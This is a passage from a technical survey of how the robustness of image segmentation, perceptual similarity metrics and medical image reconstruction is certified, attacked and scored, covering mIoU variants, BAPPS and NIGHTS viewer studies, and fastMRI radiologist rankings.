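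The simple method bounds each step of the IoU formula separately. Suppose the true box runs from 0 to 10 along both axes, and each side of the predicted box may be off by up to 1 in either direction.

- The area of the predicted box lies between 8 · 8 = 64 and 12 · 12 = 144.
- Its intersection with the true box lies between 64 and 100.
- The union is 100 plus the area minus the intersection, so it lies between 100 + 64 − 100 = 64 and 100 + 144 − 64 = 180.
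- IoU therefore lies between 64/180 = 0.36 and 100/64 = 1.56.

The upper limit is impossible. The lower limit is far too low because it combines the smallest intersection with the largest box, and no single box has both.

The better method works because IoU falls whenever one side of the box moves further from its true position while the others stay put. The lowest IoU therefore occurs with every side at one end of its interval, which leaves 16 boxes to check. Here the smallest box, from 1 to 9 in both directions, has the lowest IoU, 64/100 = 0.64. The largest box has 100/144 = 0.69, and a box shifted by 1 in both directions has 81/119 = 0.68. The highest IoU is 1 because the true position of each side lies inside its interval. The exact range is 0.64 to 1, so the box always meets the usual threshold of 0.5, which the simple method fails to prove. If the intervals for opposite sides overlap,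 the box may have no area, and the lower bound is 0.

Chiang and colleagues check the same 16 boxes after median smoothing. Both methods compare predictions with the true box, so they certify worst-case performance, although Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. Replacing the true box with the box predicted on the clean input gives a stability certificate using the same arithmetic.

Cohen and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits and on runways in simulated views from a landing aircraft, using 40 images of each. The perturbations were noise of up to 0.002 per pixel value, about half a grey level, and small changes in brightness and contrast. The networks had only a few layers and returned a single box. The exact interval gave better results than the simple one. The method is hard to scale because the verifier's intervals tend to widen with each layer and large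 detectors contain operations that it may not support.

### Guarantees for random perturbations

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, reach larger segmentation networks by guaranteeing less. They use conformal inference, a statistical method that predicts where a new observation will fall from the ranking of earlier ones. The user first chooses a probability distribution over the allowed perturbations. The method then proceeds as follows:

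1. Draw perturbed images from the distribution, run the network on them, and enclose the resulting scores in a convex shape.
2. Add a "clipping block" that restricts the network's output to this shape.
3. Draw a second set of images and measure how far the original output differs from the clipped one in each case.
4. Enlarge the shape by one of the largest differences, and read off a range for every class score at every pixel.

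A pixel counts as robust if the lowest possible score of its original class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. It is non-robust if a different class meets this condition. If the score ranges overlap so that no class meets it, the pixel's status is unknown.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the size of the second set. Suppose it has 1,000 images and the user enlarges the shape by the largest difference. The result would cover less than 99% of all perturbations only if all 1,000 draws missed the most extreme 1%, and the chance of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The number of pixels doesn't affect this calculation because each draw gives one difference for the whole mask, whereas SegCertify has to correct for millions of separate tests.

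The two probabilities mean different things, however. There is a 0.1% chance that sampling error makes SegCertify's certificate wrong. Otherwise, no perturbation within the radius can change a certified pixel to another class. With the conformal guarantee, up to 1% of the perturbations may change a "robust" pixel even without sampling error. This is reasonable for random faults such as sensor noise, if the chosen distribution matches the real one.

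Hashemi and colleagues describe their perturbations as adversarial, but an attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random. In a 256 by 256 colour image, which has 196,608 values, a random perturbation typically has about 1/443 of its length along any given direction. If a mask changes once a tenth of the budget points in one particular direction, an attacker can find that direction by following the gradient. A random draw would have to land about 44 standard deviations from its average to change the mask this way, so a sample of any practical size would miss the weakness.

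## Attack experiments on segmentation models

Researchers who want to know how badly a model can fail use gradient-based attacks instead of random perturbations. The metric they choose to measure the damage affects which attack looks strongest and can change which of two models looks more robust.

### Early attacks

The first attacks on segmentation models date from 2017 and 2018. Cihang Xie and colleagues published Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which adds up the losses of all pixels the model still classifies correctly, moves the image along the gradient of that sum, and repeats until a chosen share of the pixels is misclassified. Anurag Arnab and colleagues tested a range of segmentation networks against attacks designed for classifiers. Both groups measured the damage by mIoU.

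These attacks were weak by later standards. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022) introduced ALMAProx, which searches for the smallest perturbation that mislabels 99% of the pixels. On Cityscapes street scenes with the widely used DeepLabV3+ network, DAG typically needed an ℓ∞ change of about 6/255 to reach that target, while ALMAProx needed 0.24/255. Arnab's group had reported an mIoU of about 50% at 1/255, whereas ALMAProx reduced mIoU to 2.1% at 0.55/255. Differences between the networks may explain part of that gap, but the early results clearly made segmentation models look much more robust than they were.

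### Attacks designed for a particular score

An attack on a segmentation model has to change hundreds of thousands of labels with a single perturbation, rather than the one label a classifier outputs. Croce and colleagues explain why cross-entropy, the usual loss, works poorly for this. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class, and its gradient grows as p falls. With 21 classes, a misclassified pixel with p = 0.01 has at least three times as much influence on the perturbation as a correctly classified pixel with p = 0.9. The attack therefore optimizes the perturbation mostly for pixels that are already misclassified.

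They propose three losses that avoid this:

- Masked cross-entropy drops every pixel that is already wrong. The risk is that a dropped pixel may flip back.
- The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true label. Its gradient vanishes as p approaches zero, so flipped pixels lose their influence gradually.
- Balanced masked cross-entropy also divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class. If birds cover 1% of the training pixels and background covers 74%, a bird pixel counts 74 times as much as a background pixel.

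The balanced loss targets mIoU. Since no attacker can minimise class-wise mIoU one image at a time, the loss lowers an upper bound on it, the average accuracy over classes. This bound does not count a class's false positives against that class. Suppose a test set has 1,000 bird pixels and 99,000 background pixels, all labelled correctly, and an attack turns 1,000 background pixels into "bird". The average class accuracy falls only to 99.5%, while mIoU falls to 74.5%, because half of the predicted bird pixels are now false. Since such errors barely lower the average accuracy, an attack that minimises it gains little by causing them, and the true worst-case mIoU may be lower than the one the attack finds.

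Each attack runs for 300 steps. It starts with twice the permitted budget, drops to 1.5 times, and runs the last 120 steps within the permitted budget. Croce and colleagues found that this usually did more damage than running all 300 steps at the permitted budget.

They tested the attacks on their own robust model for PASCAL VOC. To make it, they had started from an image classifier that was already robust and trained it on attacked images (adversarial training). The results below are for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

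| Attack | Pixel accuracy | Class-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 75.9% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 73.9% | 41.3% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 74.0% | 40.6% |
| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 77.4% | 38.4% |
| Worst case over the three | 71.7% | 34.6% |

The Jensen–Shannon attack lowers pixel accuracy more, while the balanced attack lowers mIoU more. Compared with the worst case over all three attacks, running only the balanced attack would overstate the model's robust accuracy by nearly six percentage points, and running only the Jensen–Shannon attack would overstate its mIoU by nearly seven. Which attack is stronger also depends on the budget, since at 4/255 the Jensen–Shannon attack was stronger on both scores.

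Combining attacks is easy for pixel accuracy, because one can keep the most damaging attack for each image. For class-wise mIoU, the most damaging attack for one image depends on the attacks chosen for all the others, and three attacks on 1,449 images give far too many combinations to try. Croce and colleagues start with the single best attack, then go through the images in random order and switch to another attack wherever this lowers the overall mIoU. They stop when no switch helps, usually after five to ten rounds. The result is an upper bound on the worst-case mIoU, though it may not be the lowest mIoU possible.

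The two scores can also rank models differently. A larger version of the network, trained by the same team, had slightly lower worst-case accuracy at 8/255 than the smaller version (71.0% against 71.7%) but higher mIoU (36.4% against 34.6%).

### Twenty-two robust models under three scores

Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks, all at 8/255, on 22 adversarially trained models. They kept the most damaging attack for each image and reported pixel accuracy, class-wise mIoU and image-wise mIoU.

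For many models, the choice of measure made no difference. Several published methods, including DDC-AT, train on half clean and half attacked images, and every model trained this way scored close to zero on all three measures. Most withstood perturbations of up to about 0.5/255, compared with 0.25/255 for models without adversarial training. Both limits are smaller than one step of the colour scale.

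Measured robustness depended heavily on which attacks were used. One DDC-AT model for Cityscapes had a clean image-wise mIoU of 49.6%. The weakest single attack reduced this only to 45.3%, so the model would have seemed robust if no other attack had been tried. The strongest single attack reduced it to 0.64%, and taking the most effective attack for each image reduced it to 0.02%.

The scores give conflicting results for the models trained only on attacked images. The table compares SegPGD-AT-100, which Halmosi and colleagues trained themselves, with two models that they took from Croce's team and call SEA-AT. Each cell gives the clean score, then the score under attack.

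| PASCAL VOC | SegPGD-AT-100 | SEA-AT, tiny | SEA-AT, small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 79.12 / 46.15 | 92.75 / 71.84 | 93.10 / 70.57 |
| Class-wise mIoU | 23.27 / 5.88 | 72.09 / 32.79 | 73.53 / 32.66 |
| Image-wise mIoU | 36.10 / 13.31 | 74.07 / 13.20 | 75.11 / 12.89 |
| Pixel accuracy without background | 38.46 / 9.06 | 86.39 / 52.99 | 88.53 / 55.50 |

Under attack, the tiny SEA-AT model leads SegPGD-AT-100 by 26 points in pixel accuracy and 27 points in class-wise mIoU. It has no lead in image-wise mIoU. The SEA-AT models are still preferable because they are far better on clean images, but the claim that they are much more robust depends on the choice of metric.

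#### Size bias

Halmosi and colleagues attribute the low image-wise scores to a size bias, in which the SEA-AT models preserve large objects at the expense of small ones. Losing small objects hardly changes the class-wise score. Their sample pictures, in which small birds are erased, fit this explanation.

Erased objects don't seem to be the whole explanation, though. In the supplementary results for the tiny SEA-AT model, the weakest attack lowers pixel accuracy only from 92.75% to 92.37% and class-wise mIoU from 72% to 69%, but it lowers image-wise mIoU from 74% to 20%. Erased objects can't account for a drop that large. If an attack deletes the only object in a picture and leaves the background alone, the background still has an IoU near 1, so the mean over the two classes is about 0.5. With two object classes, the mean is about 0.33.

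Stray pixels could cause the collapse. Suppose a model segments a picture of a bird with an IoU of 0.95 for the background and 0.80 for the bird, a mean of 0.875. If an attack adds a single pixel from each of seven other classes, those classes enter the average with an IoU of 0, and the mean drops to 1.75/9 = 0.19. This assumes that the average leaves out classes that appear in neither mask. The published formula is ambiguous on this point, but the clean score would be well above 74% if absent classes counted as 1, and far below it if they counted as 0.

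The low image-wise scores probably mix two kinds of damage: lost objects and specks of pixels given the wrong class. Lost objects are much worse for a car that has to brake for pedestrians. The share of objects that disappear, broken down by size, would measure that loss directly.

#### Background pixels

On PASCAL VOC, a mask that labels every pixel as background keeps its accuracy of about 74% under any attack, which is higher than the 71.84% of the most accurate model in the study. It would also do well on image-wise mIoU. In a picture with 74% background and one object class, it scores (0.74 + 0)/2 = 0.37, almost three times the robust models' average. Of the three metrics, only class-wise mIoU gives it a low score, 0.74/21 or about 3.5%.

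Halmosi and colleagues therefore repeated every measurement without the background pixels. SegPGD-AT-100 labeled only 38% of the object pixels correctly even on clean images, so most of its apparent robustness came from the background. Leaving out the background also restores the SEA-AT models' lead in image-wise mIoU, with 7.3% for the tiny version against 3.6% for SegPGD-AT-100. Under attack, the tiny SEA-AT model scores slightly higher than the small one on all three metrics when the background is included, but lower on all three when it is left out.

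Croce and colleagues object to ignoring the background during training and attack, because no real attacker would leave those pixels alone. That is a good reason to let the attack change background pixels, but evaluators can still score the objects separately.

### Is mIoU biased towards small regions or large ones?

Rony and colleagues reject mIoU as a measure of attack success because it is "biased towards small regions". Halmosi and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that class-wise mIoU hides the loss of small objects. Both are right, because Rony's complaint concerns the average over classes and Halmosi's concerns what happens within a class.

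In a hypothetical test set, eleven street scenes contain 900,000 pixels of road, 90,000 of car and 10,000 of pedestrian in total. The road and car pixels are spread evenly over the scenes. Each scene has one pedestrian, who covers 9,000 pixels in one scene and 100 in each of the other ten. The model labels every pixel correctly until an attack does one of three things.

| Damage | Wrong pixels | Class-wise mIoU | Image-wise mIoU |
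|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 road pixels, spread evenly over the scenes, become "car" | 0.9% | 0.966 | 0.966 |
| The large pedestrian becomes "road" | 0.9% | 0.697 | 0.967 |
| All ten small pedestrians become "road" | 0.1% | 0.966 | 0.697 |

The first two rows have the same number of wrong pixels, but the class-wise mean falls nine times as far when those pixels belong to the rare class, which is the bias Rony and colleagues object to. But within the pedestrian class, the large pedestrian holds 90% of the pixels, so missing the other ten of the eleven people barely lowers the class-wise mean. Halmosi and colleagues found this second bias.

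Rony's team instead measures the attack pixel success rate, which is the share of labelled pixels that the model gets wrong, whatever their class. An attack succeeds on an image when the rate reaches 99%, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. This suits their purpose of comparing how well different algorithms solve the same optimisation problem. It would be a poor measure of safety, because an attack that removes every pedestrian from the model's prediction but leaves the road unchanged counts as a failure.

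They also note that scrambling the whole mask produces an unrealistic scene that a system could easily filter out. For PASCAL VOC, they therefore tried a more plausible target, an all-background mask. Against DeepLabV3+, this typically took a perturbation of 0.25/255, slightly less than the 0.32/255 needed to make 99% of pixels wrong. The resulting mask would contain no objects and have a pixel accuracy of around 74%.

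The ranking of attacks can depend on the model, even under the same success criterion. Croce and colleagues compared their masked attack with ALMAProx on 160 images, using the 99% criterion. The two performed about equally well on a model without adversarial training. On the robust model at 32/255, ALMAProx failed on 77% of the images and the masked attack on none.

### Error or change

The scores so far all compare the attacked mask with the ground truth, so they measure worst-case performance. They also give some information about stability, because the share of differing pixels obeys the triangle inequality. The tiny SEA-AT model gets 7.25% of pixels wrong on clean images and 28.16% wrong under attack. On average, the attack must therefore have changed between 20.9% and 35.4% of the pixels in its masks.

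The same calculation is much less informative for mIoU. One minus class-wise mIoU is also a metric, with a clean error of 0.279 and an attacked error of 0.672, so the class-wise mIoU between the model's clean and attacked masks lies between 5% and 61%. Finding out how far the mask moved therefore requires measuring it directly.

Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt (2020), in *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training*, divide the attacked mIoU by the clean mIoU, since models with different clean scores are otherwise hard to compare. The ratio measures relative loss of quality, because both scores are computed against the ground truth. It ranks the models above in opposite orders depending on whether the mIoU is class-wise or image-wise. The tiny SEA-AT model keeps 45% of its clean class-wise mIoU and SegPGD-AT-100 keeps 25%, but the image-wise figures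 are 18% and 37%. A high ratio can also result from a low clean score.

*Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) describes attacks that aim to change the model's clean output and use no ground truth. The attacker picks a target region and a separate region to perturb, then searches for a perturbation that makes the model's original labels unlikely in the target region and preserves them everywhere else. In a street scene, a change to a building could make a nearby car disappear from the mask.

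In these experiments, more accurate networks were more vulnerable to the attack because they use a larger part of the image to label each pixel. An attack could succeed by altering less than 1% of the image. The attacks that gave vehicles the label of the nearest background were tested only on scenes where vehicles cover at least 8% of the picture, so we can infer little from these results about small or distant objects.

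### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Class-wise mIoU remains the usual score. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, lists the drop in mIoU as a standard measure for segmentation. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) still uses the two older network designs that Halmosi's group studied, the same budget of 8/255 and mIoU as its only metric. Its attack is fast, pushing mIoU below 3% within ten steps, but slower attacks had already reduced many of the older models to zero, so we can learn little more about such models from a lower mIoU.

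The same floor makes it hard to rank newer networks. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a large benchmark, an attack called CosPGD reduced almost every segmentation model to an mIoU near zero, and its results had no visible correlation with those of other attacks. On ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes, a weaker attack with a budget of 2/255 left SegFormer with an mIoU of 3.8% and Mask2Former with 0.35%. The scores differ tenfold, but neither network is usable at that level. It would be more useful to compare the models at a smaller budget, or to compare the budgets at which each first loses an object.

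Attack rankings have not carried over well between studies either. In experiments by Croce et al., CosPGD was consistently weaker than SegPGD, an older attack. They wrote their own version of CosPGD because the original code was not available, and a difference in implementation or step size might explain why CosPGD looks so strong in the benchmark.

*SegPAR* (2026) gives the best recent evidence that classes fail at different rates, so a single mean over all classes would not show which ones fail first. Its attacker sees only the predicted labels and changes only a few pixels. Earlier attacks of this kind tend to concentrate on a few dominant regions, so *SegPAR* attacks the predicted regions of each class in parallel. Traffic signs, traffic lights, pedestrians and riders lost most of their IoU within about 200 queries to the model, much earlier than under a previous attack, RFPAR.

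The same study found that adversarial training helped substantially on Cityscapes, and DDC-AT was one of the two defences it tested. Halmosi and colleagues had reduced DDC-AT models on that dataset to an accuracy of 0.04% or less. These findings are compatible because Halmosi and colleagues' attack can follow the gradient and change every pixel slightly, while the attack in *SegPAR* can do neither. *SegPAR* also suggests that large images make it harder to find the few vulnerable pixels. If so, a better search might remove part of the apparent protection.

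Some of the older conclusions are better supported than others. These newer results give no evidence that the half-clean training methods withstand an attacker who can follow the gradient. The SEA-AT models' lead over SegPGD-AT-100 is well established for pixel accuracy and class-wise mIoU, but not for image-wise mIoU with the background included.

#### Promptable models

Promptable models segment whatever the user indicates. The best known, Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), takes an image and a prompt, such as a point or a box, and returns a mask of the object there. The attacker may not know the prompt in advance, so a perturbation has to work for many prompts.

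*Robust SAM* (2025) constructs attacks that work for both point and box prompts. In one example, the mask that the original model produces under attack has an mIoU of only 0.26 with the ground truth. The paper also reports that adjusting 512 of the model's parameters makes it much more robust while preserving most of its normal performance.

An attack that works on one version of SAM may not work on the next. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) found that existing attacks perform differently on SAM and on its successor for video, SAM 2, in which the prompt steers the model more strongly and consecutive frames influence each other. The paper's own attack searches for one perturbation that works on any image. During the search, it divides each frame into regions and gives each region a random prompt, so that the perturbation does not depend on the prompt. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks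 on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) extends this line of work to SAM 3 and tests its attack on four video benchmarks, again using mIoU against the ground truth.

Ground truth is a less obvious reference for promptable segmentation models than for older ones. A point on a cyclist's jacket could mean the jacket, the rider, or the rider and the bicycle together. If the annotators outlined the rider and the model returns the jacket, IoU is low before any attack begins. Comparing the attacked mask with the model's own clean mask for the same prompt would separate that ambiguity from the effect of the attack. Averaging IoU over prompts would also give a distant pedestrian the same weight as a bus, if the prompts include the pedestrian.

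## Studies with human viewers and medical experts

Attack experiments measure damage with a score, but they can't show whether the score is a sensible choice. For images and scans, researchers can test this by asking people. Changes that are small under a good distance should also look small to a viewer, or leave a doctor's diagnosis unchanged.

### Two ways to ask viewers

Most studies ask people to compare images rather than rate them. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) explains that people struggle to score the similarity of image pairs consistently, but make relative comparisons more reliably. In the usual design, two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), a viewer sees a reference image and two altered versions and picks the version closer to the reference. The 2AFC score of a distance is how often it agrees with viewers, so guessing gives 50%. If four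 out of five viewers pick the same version, a distance that also picks it scores 80% for those three images, and one that picks the other scores 20%.

In a same-or-different test, the viewer sees two images briefly, one after the other, and says whether they were identical. This question has a correct answer, but a 2AFC question may not, because viewers can choose which kind of similarity to go by. Zhang and colleagues give the example of asking whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle.

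### BAPPS, the data behind LPIPS

Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 2AFC judgements for the BAPPS dataset through Amazon's crowdsourcing site. Viewers compared image patches of 64 by 64 pixels and took about three seconds per choice. Roughly 350,000 judgements covered artificial distortions, such as blur, noise, small shifts and the artefacts of 96 small neural networks. The rest covered outputs of real algorithms that enlarge, deblur or colourise images or fill in missing video frames.

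| 2AFC score | Artificial distortions | Algorithm outputs | Average of six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 68.9% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 69.7% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| Features of an untrained network | 70.6% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet version) | 78.7% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| People, as published | 82.6% | 69.5% | 73.9% |
| People, corrected | 78.3% | 61.9% | 67.4% |

LPIPS beat L2 and SSIM, and even a network with random weights did slightly better than both. LPIPS had a smaller lead on the outputs of real algorithms, partly because Zhang and colleagues had fitted it to distortions like those in the first column. On colourised images, L2 scored 63.5%, and the nine versions of LPIPS scored between 62.5% and 65.6%.

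The last row corrects the published figures for people, which are too high. Zhang and colleagues took the share p of five viewers who chose one version and computed p² + (1 − p)². This is the chance that two randomly drawn votes agree when the same vote can be drawn twice, which happens a fifth of the time. Viewers choosing at random would therefore appear to agree 60% of the time instead of 50%. Excluding the cases where a vote is compared with itself lowers the overall figure from 73.9% to (0.739 − 0.2)/0.8 = 67.4%.

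LPIPS therefore agrees with a randomly chosen viewer slightly more often than another viewer does. This is possible because a distance can match the majority every time, while individual viewers sometimes don't. The human score is thus not a ceiling, although later work often treats it as one. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses a ceiling of 83%, which matches the published figure for artificial distortions. The low scores on algorithm outputs reflect disagreement among viewers as much as weaknesses in the distances, since two people agree on only about 62% of those triplets.

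To check the 2AFC results, Zhang and colleagues collected 28,800 same-or-different judgements. Each patch appeared for one second, with a quarter of a second between patches. Viewers called 28% of the distorted patches "same". Methods that did well on the 2AFC test also tended to do well on this one, with a correlation of 0.93.

### NIGHTS, the data behind DreamSim

Fu and colleagues generated 100,000 triplets of whole images with Stable Diffusion, using one prompt per triplet. Over ten rounds of two-alternative forced-choice (2AFC) voting, they dropped every triplet on which viewers disagreed and kept only those with at least six valid votes. The resulting dataset, NIGHTS, has 20,019 triplets and about 142,000 votes. DreamSim, which combines three networks fine-tuned on NIGHTS, agreed with the viewers on 96.2% of the test triplets, compared with 90.8% for the same networks before fine-tuning.

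This 96.2% is not comparable to the 70% for LPIPS on BAPPS. NIGHTS has a ceiling of 100% only because Fu and colleagues removed the difficult cases, about four fifths of the original triplets. Even unanimous votes don't prove that everybody would agree. If 90% of people would choose the same version, seven votes would still be unanimous 48% of the time.

The same-or-different part of NIGHTS is small. Each image appeared for half a second, and viewers called 20% of the altered images identical to the reference. Fu and colleagues kept only the triplets in which exactly one of the two altered versions was judged identical. Their table lists 137 such triplets, made up of 411 images, but their text gives the number of triplets as 411. Ghazanfari and colleagues could not use this part for *LipSim* because it was not yet public.

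### Results from 2026

Zhao, Lin and Zhu (2026), in *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment*, compared 13 distances on both datasets. Their model treats each image as a distribution of possible impressions instead of a single point, because a viewer may answer differently on another day. Wang and colleagues collected about a million judgements on a different task, in which viewers pick the odd one out of three images based on a given aspect, such as colour, pose or background.

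| Agreement with people | BAPPS | NIGHTS | Odd one out, by aspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 33.3% |
| PSNR | 63.3% | 56.9% | – |
| SSIM | 64.1% | 62.1% | – |
| LPIPS | 66.2% | 74.5% | 46.2% |
| DreamSim | 68.3% | 95.7% | 50.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues' model | 68.8% | 85.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | 58.4% |
| Wang and colleagues' model | – | – | 64.7% |
| People, as published | 73.1% | 100% by selection | 67.5% |

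On BAPPS, the best distances of 2026 are no better than LPIPS was in the original study. BAPPS may leave little room for improvement, given how often viewers disagree. LPIPS itself scores lower in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, possibly because they used another version and averaged over triplets instead of test sets. DreamSim remains the best on NIGHTS by a wide margin, and it also beats LPIPS on BAPPS.

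LPIPS and DreamSim do poorly on the odd-one-out task because they give the same answer whichever aspect the question names. Wang and colleagues trained a vision-language model to take the aspect as a text prompt. They describe a considerable gap between existing models and people, but their formula for human agreement counts each vote as agreeing with itself. With about 4.7 votes per question, removing those self-comparisons lowers human agreement to roughly 59%, which Gemini 3.1 Pro matches.

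A distance that takes a prompt could be useful for robustness, since a user could compare images by "number of pedestrians" and ignore the lighting. But it doesn't yet fully separate one aspect from the others. When the prompt was the number of objects and the reference picture showed two ducks, the model rated other pictures of two ducks as more similar to it than pictures of two other things.

Zhao and colleagues found another sign that there is no single human notion of similarity. Their model needed about ten dimensions to predict judgements about blur, noise and compression, but roughly ten times as many for the generated images in NIGHTS. Including features from the highest visual area they modelled made predictions worse for the distortions but better for NIGHTS.

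### Why a good ordering does not give a tolerance

A 2AFC score depends only on which of two distances is larger. LPIPS and its square root therefore get the same score, even though an LPIPS distance of 0.04 becomes 0.2 when we take the square root, so we can't use the score to choose ε2.

The scale of a distance can even differ between reference images without lowering its 2AFC score, because viewers only compare two versions of the same image. If a distance gave values twice as large for photographs of grass as for portraits with equally visible damage, a single ε2 would be twice as strict for grass.

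Same-or-different tests come closer to giving a tolerance, because researchers can look for the distance at which half of the viewers notice a change. Zhang and colleagues instead sorted the pairs by distance and checked whether the pairs that people confused came first, which again tests order.

A visibility threshold would also depend on the set-up. In the BAPPS test, 32 of each viewer's 40 control pairs were identical, yet viewers called only 70.4% of the controls "same", or about 28 of 40. They must have called at least 12% of the identical pairs "different". A visibility threshold is also stricter than many applications need, because a visible change can be harmless, as when a whole picture turns slightly brighter.

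The more serious problem for a robustness guarantee is that these studies report averages over changes the researchers chose. If viewers accept 95 out of 100 changes with a distance below 0.05, an attacker would look for changes like the other five. BAPPS consists mostly of blur, noise, warps and network artefacts on small patches, and the alternatives in NIGHTS are entirely new pictures. Neither dataset was designed to test a picture that stays sharp and natural everywhere but has lost one small object, which an attack on a medical reconstruction might produce.

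### Radiologists in the fastMRI challenges

The fastMRI challenges asked teams to reconstruct MRI scans from a fraction of the usual measurements, which shortens the time a patient spends in the scanner. The organisers ranked all entries by SSIM against the full scan, and radiologists then ranked the leading ones.

*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (2020) describes a challenge to reconstruct brain scans from a quarter of the measurements in one track and an eighth in another. Radiologists ranked the entries by how well they showed disease. In both tracks, their ranking had the same first place as the SSIM ranking, but second and third were reversed. In a third track, which tested models on scanners from other manufacturers, the two rankings matched.

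The reversals are weak evidence against SSIM, because the entries involved were nearly tied. In one case, the team ATB had an average SSIM of 0.960, only slightly above that of the team Neurospin, but the radiologists ranked Neurospin slightly better on average. The radiologists also agreed more with one another when the SSIM scores were further apart. SSIM thus seems to separate clearly better reconstructions from clearly worse ones, at least among the leading entries. The radiologists did not rank the rest, so SSIM may have eliminated an entry that they would have preferred.

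Individual scans are less reassuring. *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (2020), which reports on the 2019 knee-scan challenge, shows a subtle osteophyte (a small bony outgrowth) that is visible in the full scan but in none of the accelerated reconstructions. In another knee, none of the reconstructions shows a meniscus tear well. A ranking can't reveal such failures, because some entry comes first even when all of them miss the same finding.

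Average SSIM barely changes with such a loss. In an image of 320 by 320 pixels, even if SSIM fell from 1 to 0 in every window that overlaps a 10 by 10 detail, the average would drop by only 0.0026. With so few measurements, however, the scanner may never have recorded the detail, so the reconstruction method may not have caused the loss.

Reconstructions can also contain anatomy that the patient doesn't have. In the 2020 challenge, one entry produced a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another added a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid. An invented vessel only a few pixels wide lowers SSIM as little as a missing one does, but it could mislead a surgeon or a radiologist.

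### Expert advice on overlap and boundary scores

*Metrics reloaded* (2022), by Lena Maier-Hein and colleagues, is the most thorough expert guidance for segmentation; the final version appeared in *Nature Methods* in 2024. More than 70 experts in image analysis, machine learning, statistics, epidemiology, biology and medicine reached agreement through a Delphi process, in which participants answer several rounds of questionnaires and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. They started from scores already in common use and adapted them where necessary.

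Users of the framework first describe their problem, including how large the structures are relative to a pixel, how reliable the reference outlines are, and whether a miss is worse than a false alarm. By default, the framework recommends an overlap score such as Dice or IoU together with a boundary score, because overlap ignores shape and is unreliable for small structures. If the structures are consistently small and the reference outlines may be noisy, it recommends leaving out the overlap score.

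A one-pixel shift halves the IoU of a 3 by 3 pixel lesion but barely affects that of a large organ, and the shift could just as well be the annotator's error. Normalised surface distance, one of the recommended boundary scores, is the share of the two outlines that lies within a chosen tolerance of each other. With a tolerance of one pixel, the shift doesn't lower this score for either the lesion or the organ.

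Unlike a limit on Dice, this tolerance has a physical meaning. It can be set to the measured distance, in millimetres, between two experts' outlines of the same tumour. However, a boundary score can stay high even when an object is missing. If a scan contains two tumours with outlines of 400 and 12 pixels, erasing the small one lowers the score only from 1 to 800/812 = 0.985. When every lesion matters, the framework therefore treats the task as detecting separate objects, so that each missed lesion counts.

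*Metrics reloaded* records informed opinion and does not test whether following its advice leads to better treatment. Most of the advice rests on properties that anyone can check from the formulas, which makes it more convincing than a vote alone.

### Setting a tolerance with the people who use the output

Lay viewers judged overall resemblance within seconds, so they will usually accept an image as similar if it keeps its colours, layout and main object. A radiologist looks for a finding that may occupy a thousandth of the image and still decide the diagnosis. None of these studies showed the same pairs to both groups, so they don't measure how far the groups' judgements differ. Even so, a high 2AFC score is poor grounds for using LPIPS or DreamSim to set limits on a medical scan.

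To set ε2, researchers would have to show experts pairs of clean and perturbed outputs from the model being tested and ask a yes-or-no question, such as "Would this change alter your decision?" ε2 should then be below the smallest distance at which an expert answers yes. Using an average would not work, because the definition of robustness allows every change up to ε2.

Sometimes no such limit is usable. In the earlier example of a grey image with a lesion, removing the lesion gave an SSIM of 0.97, and slightly brightening the whole image gave 0.92. Any limit strict enough to rule out the removal also rules out the harmless change in brightness. The remedy is to use a different distance or to add a second requirement, for instance that a detector or a radiologist still finds the lesion.

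The choice of pairs matters as much as the question asked about them. If experts accept all of 300 randomly drawn pairs with distances below ε2, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of such pairs are unacceptable. Like the conformal guarantees for segmentation, this bound covers only random faults, so the pairs should also include outputs from the strongest available attacks, particularly those designed to remove a finding or add a false one while keeping the distance small.

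## Attack experiments on image outputs and on perceptual distances

A panel of experts can judge only the image pairs it is shown, and random noise rarely produces the worst ones. Researchers in medical image reconstruction therefore began using gradient-based attacks to search for damaging inputs. Others later applied the same attacks to the distances that measure the damage.

### Attacks on reconstruction networks

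Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks that reconstruct MRI or CT scans from incomplete measurements. The final version appeared in *PNAS* in 2020. Let x be the true image, A the scanner's measurement process and f the network, so that f(Ax) is the clean reconstruction. The attack looks for a change r to the image that makes

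½‖f(A(x + r)) − p‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

as large as possible. The first term rewards damage to the output, and the second penalises a large change to the input. If p is the clean reconstruction, the attack targets stability. If p is the true image, it targets worst-case performance. The two choices gave clearly different artefacts on AUTOMAP, a network for brain scans, though the paper contradicts itself about which choice produced which pictures.

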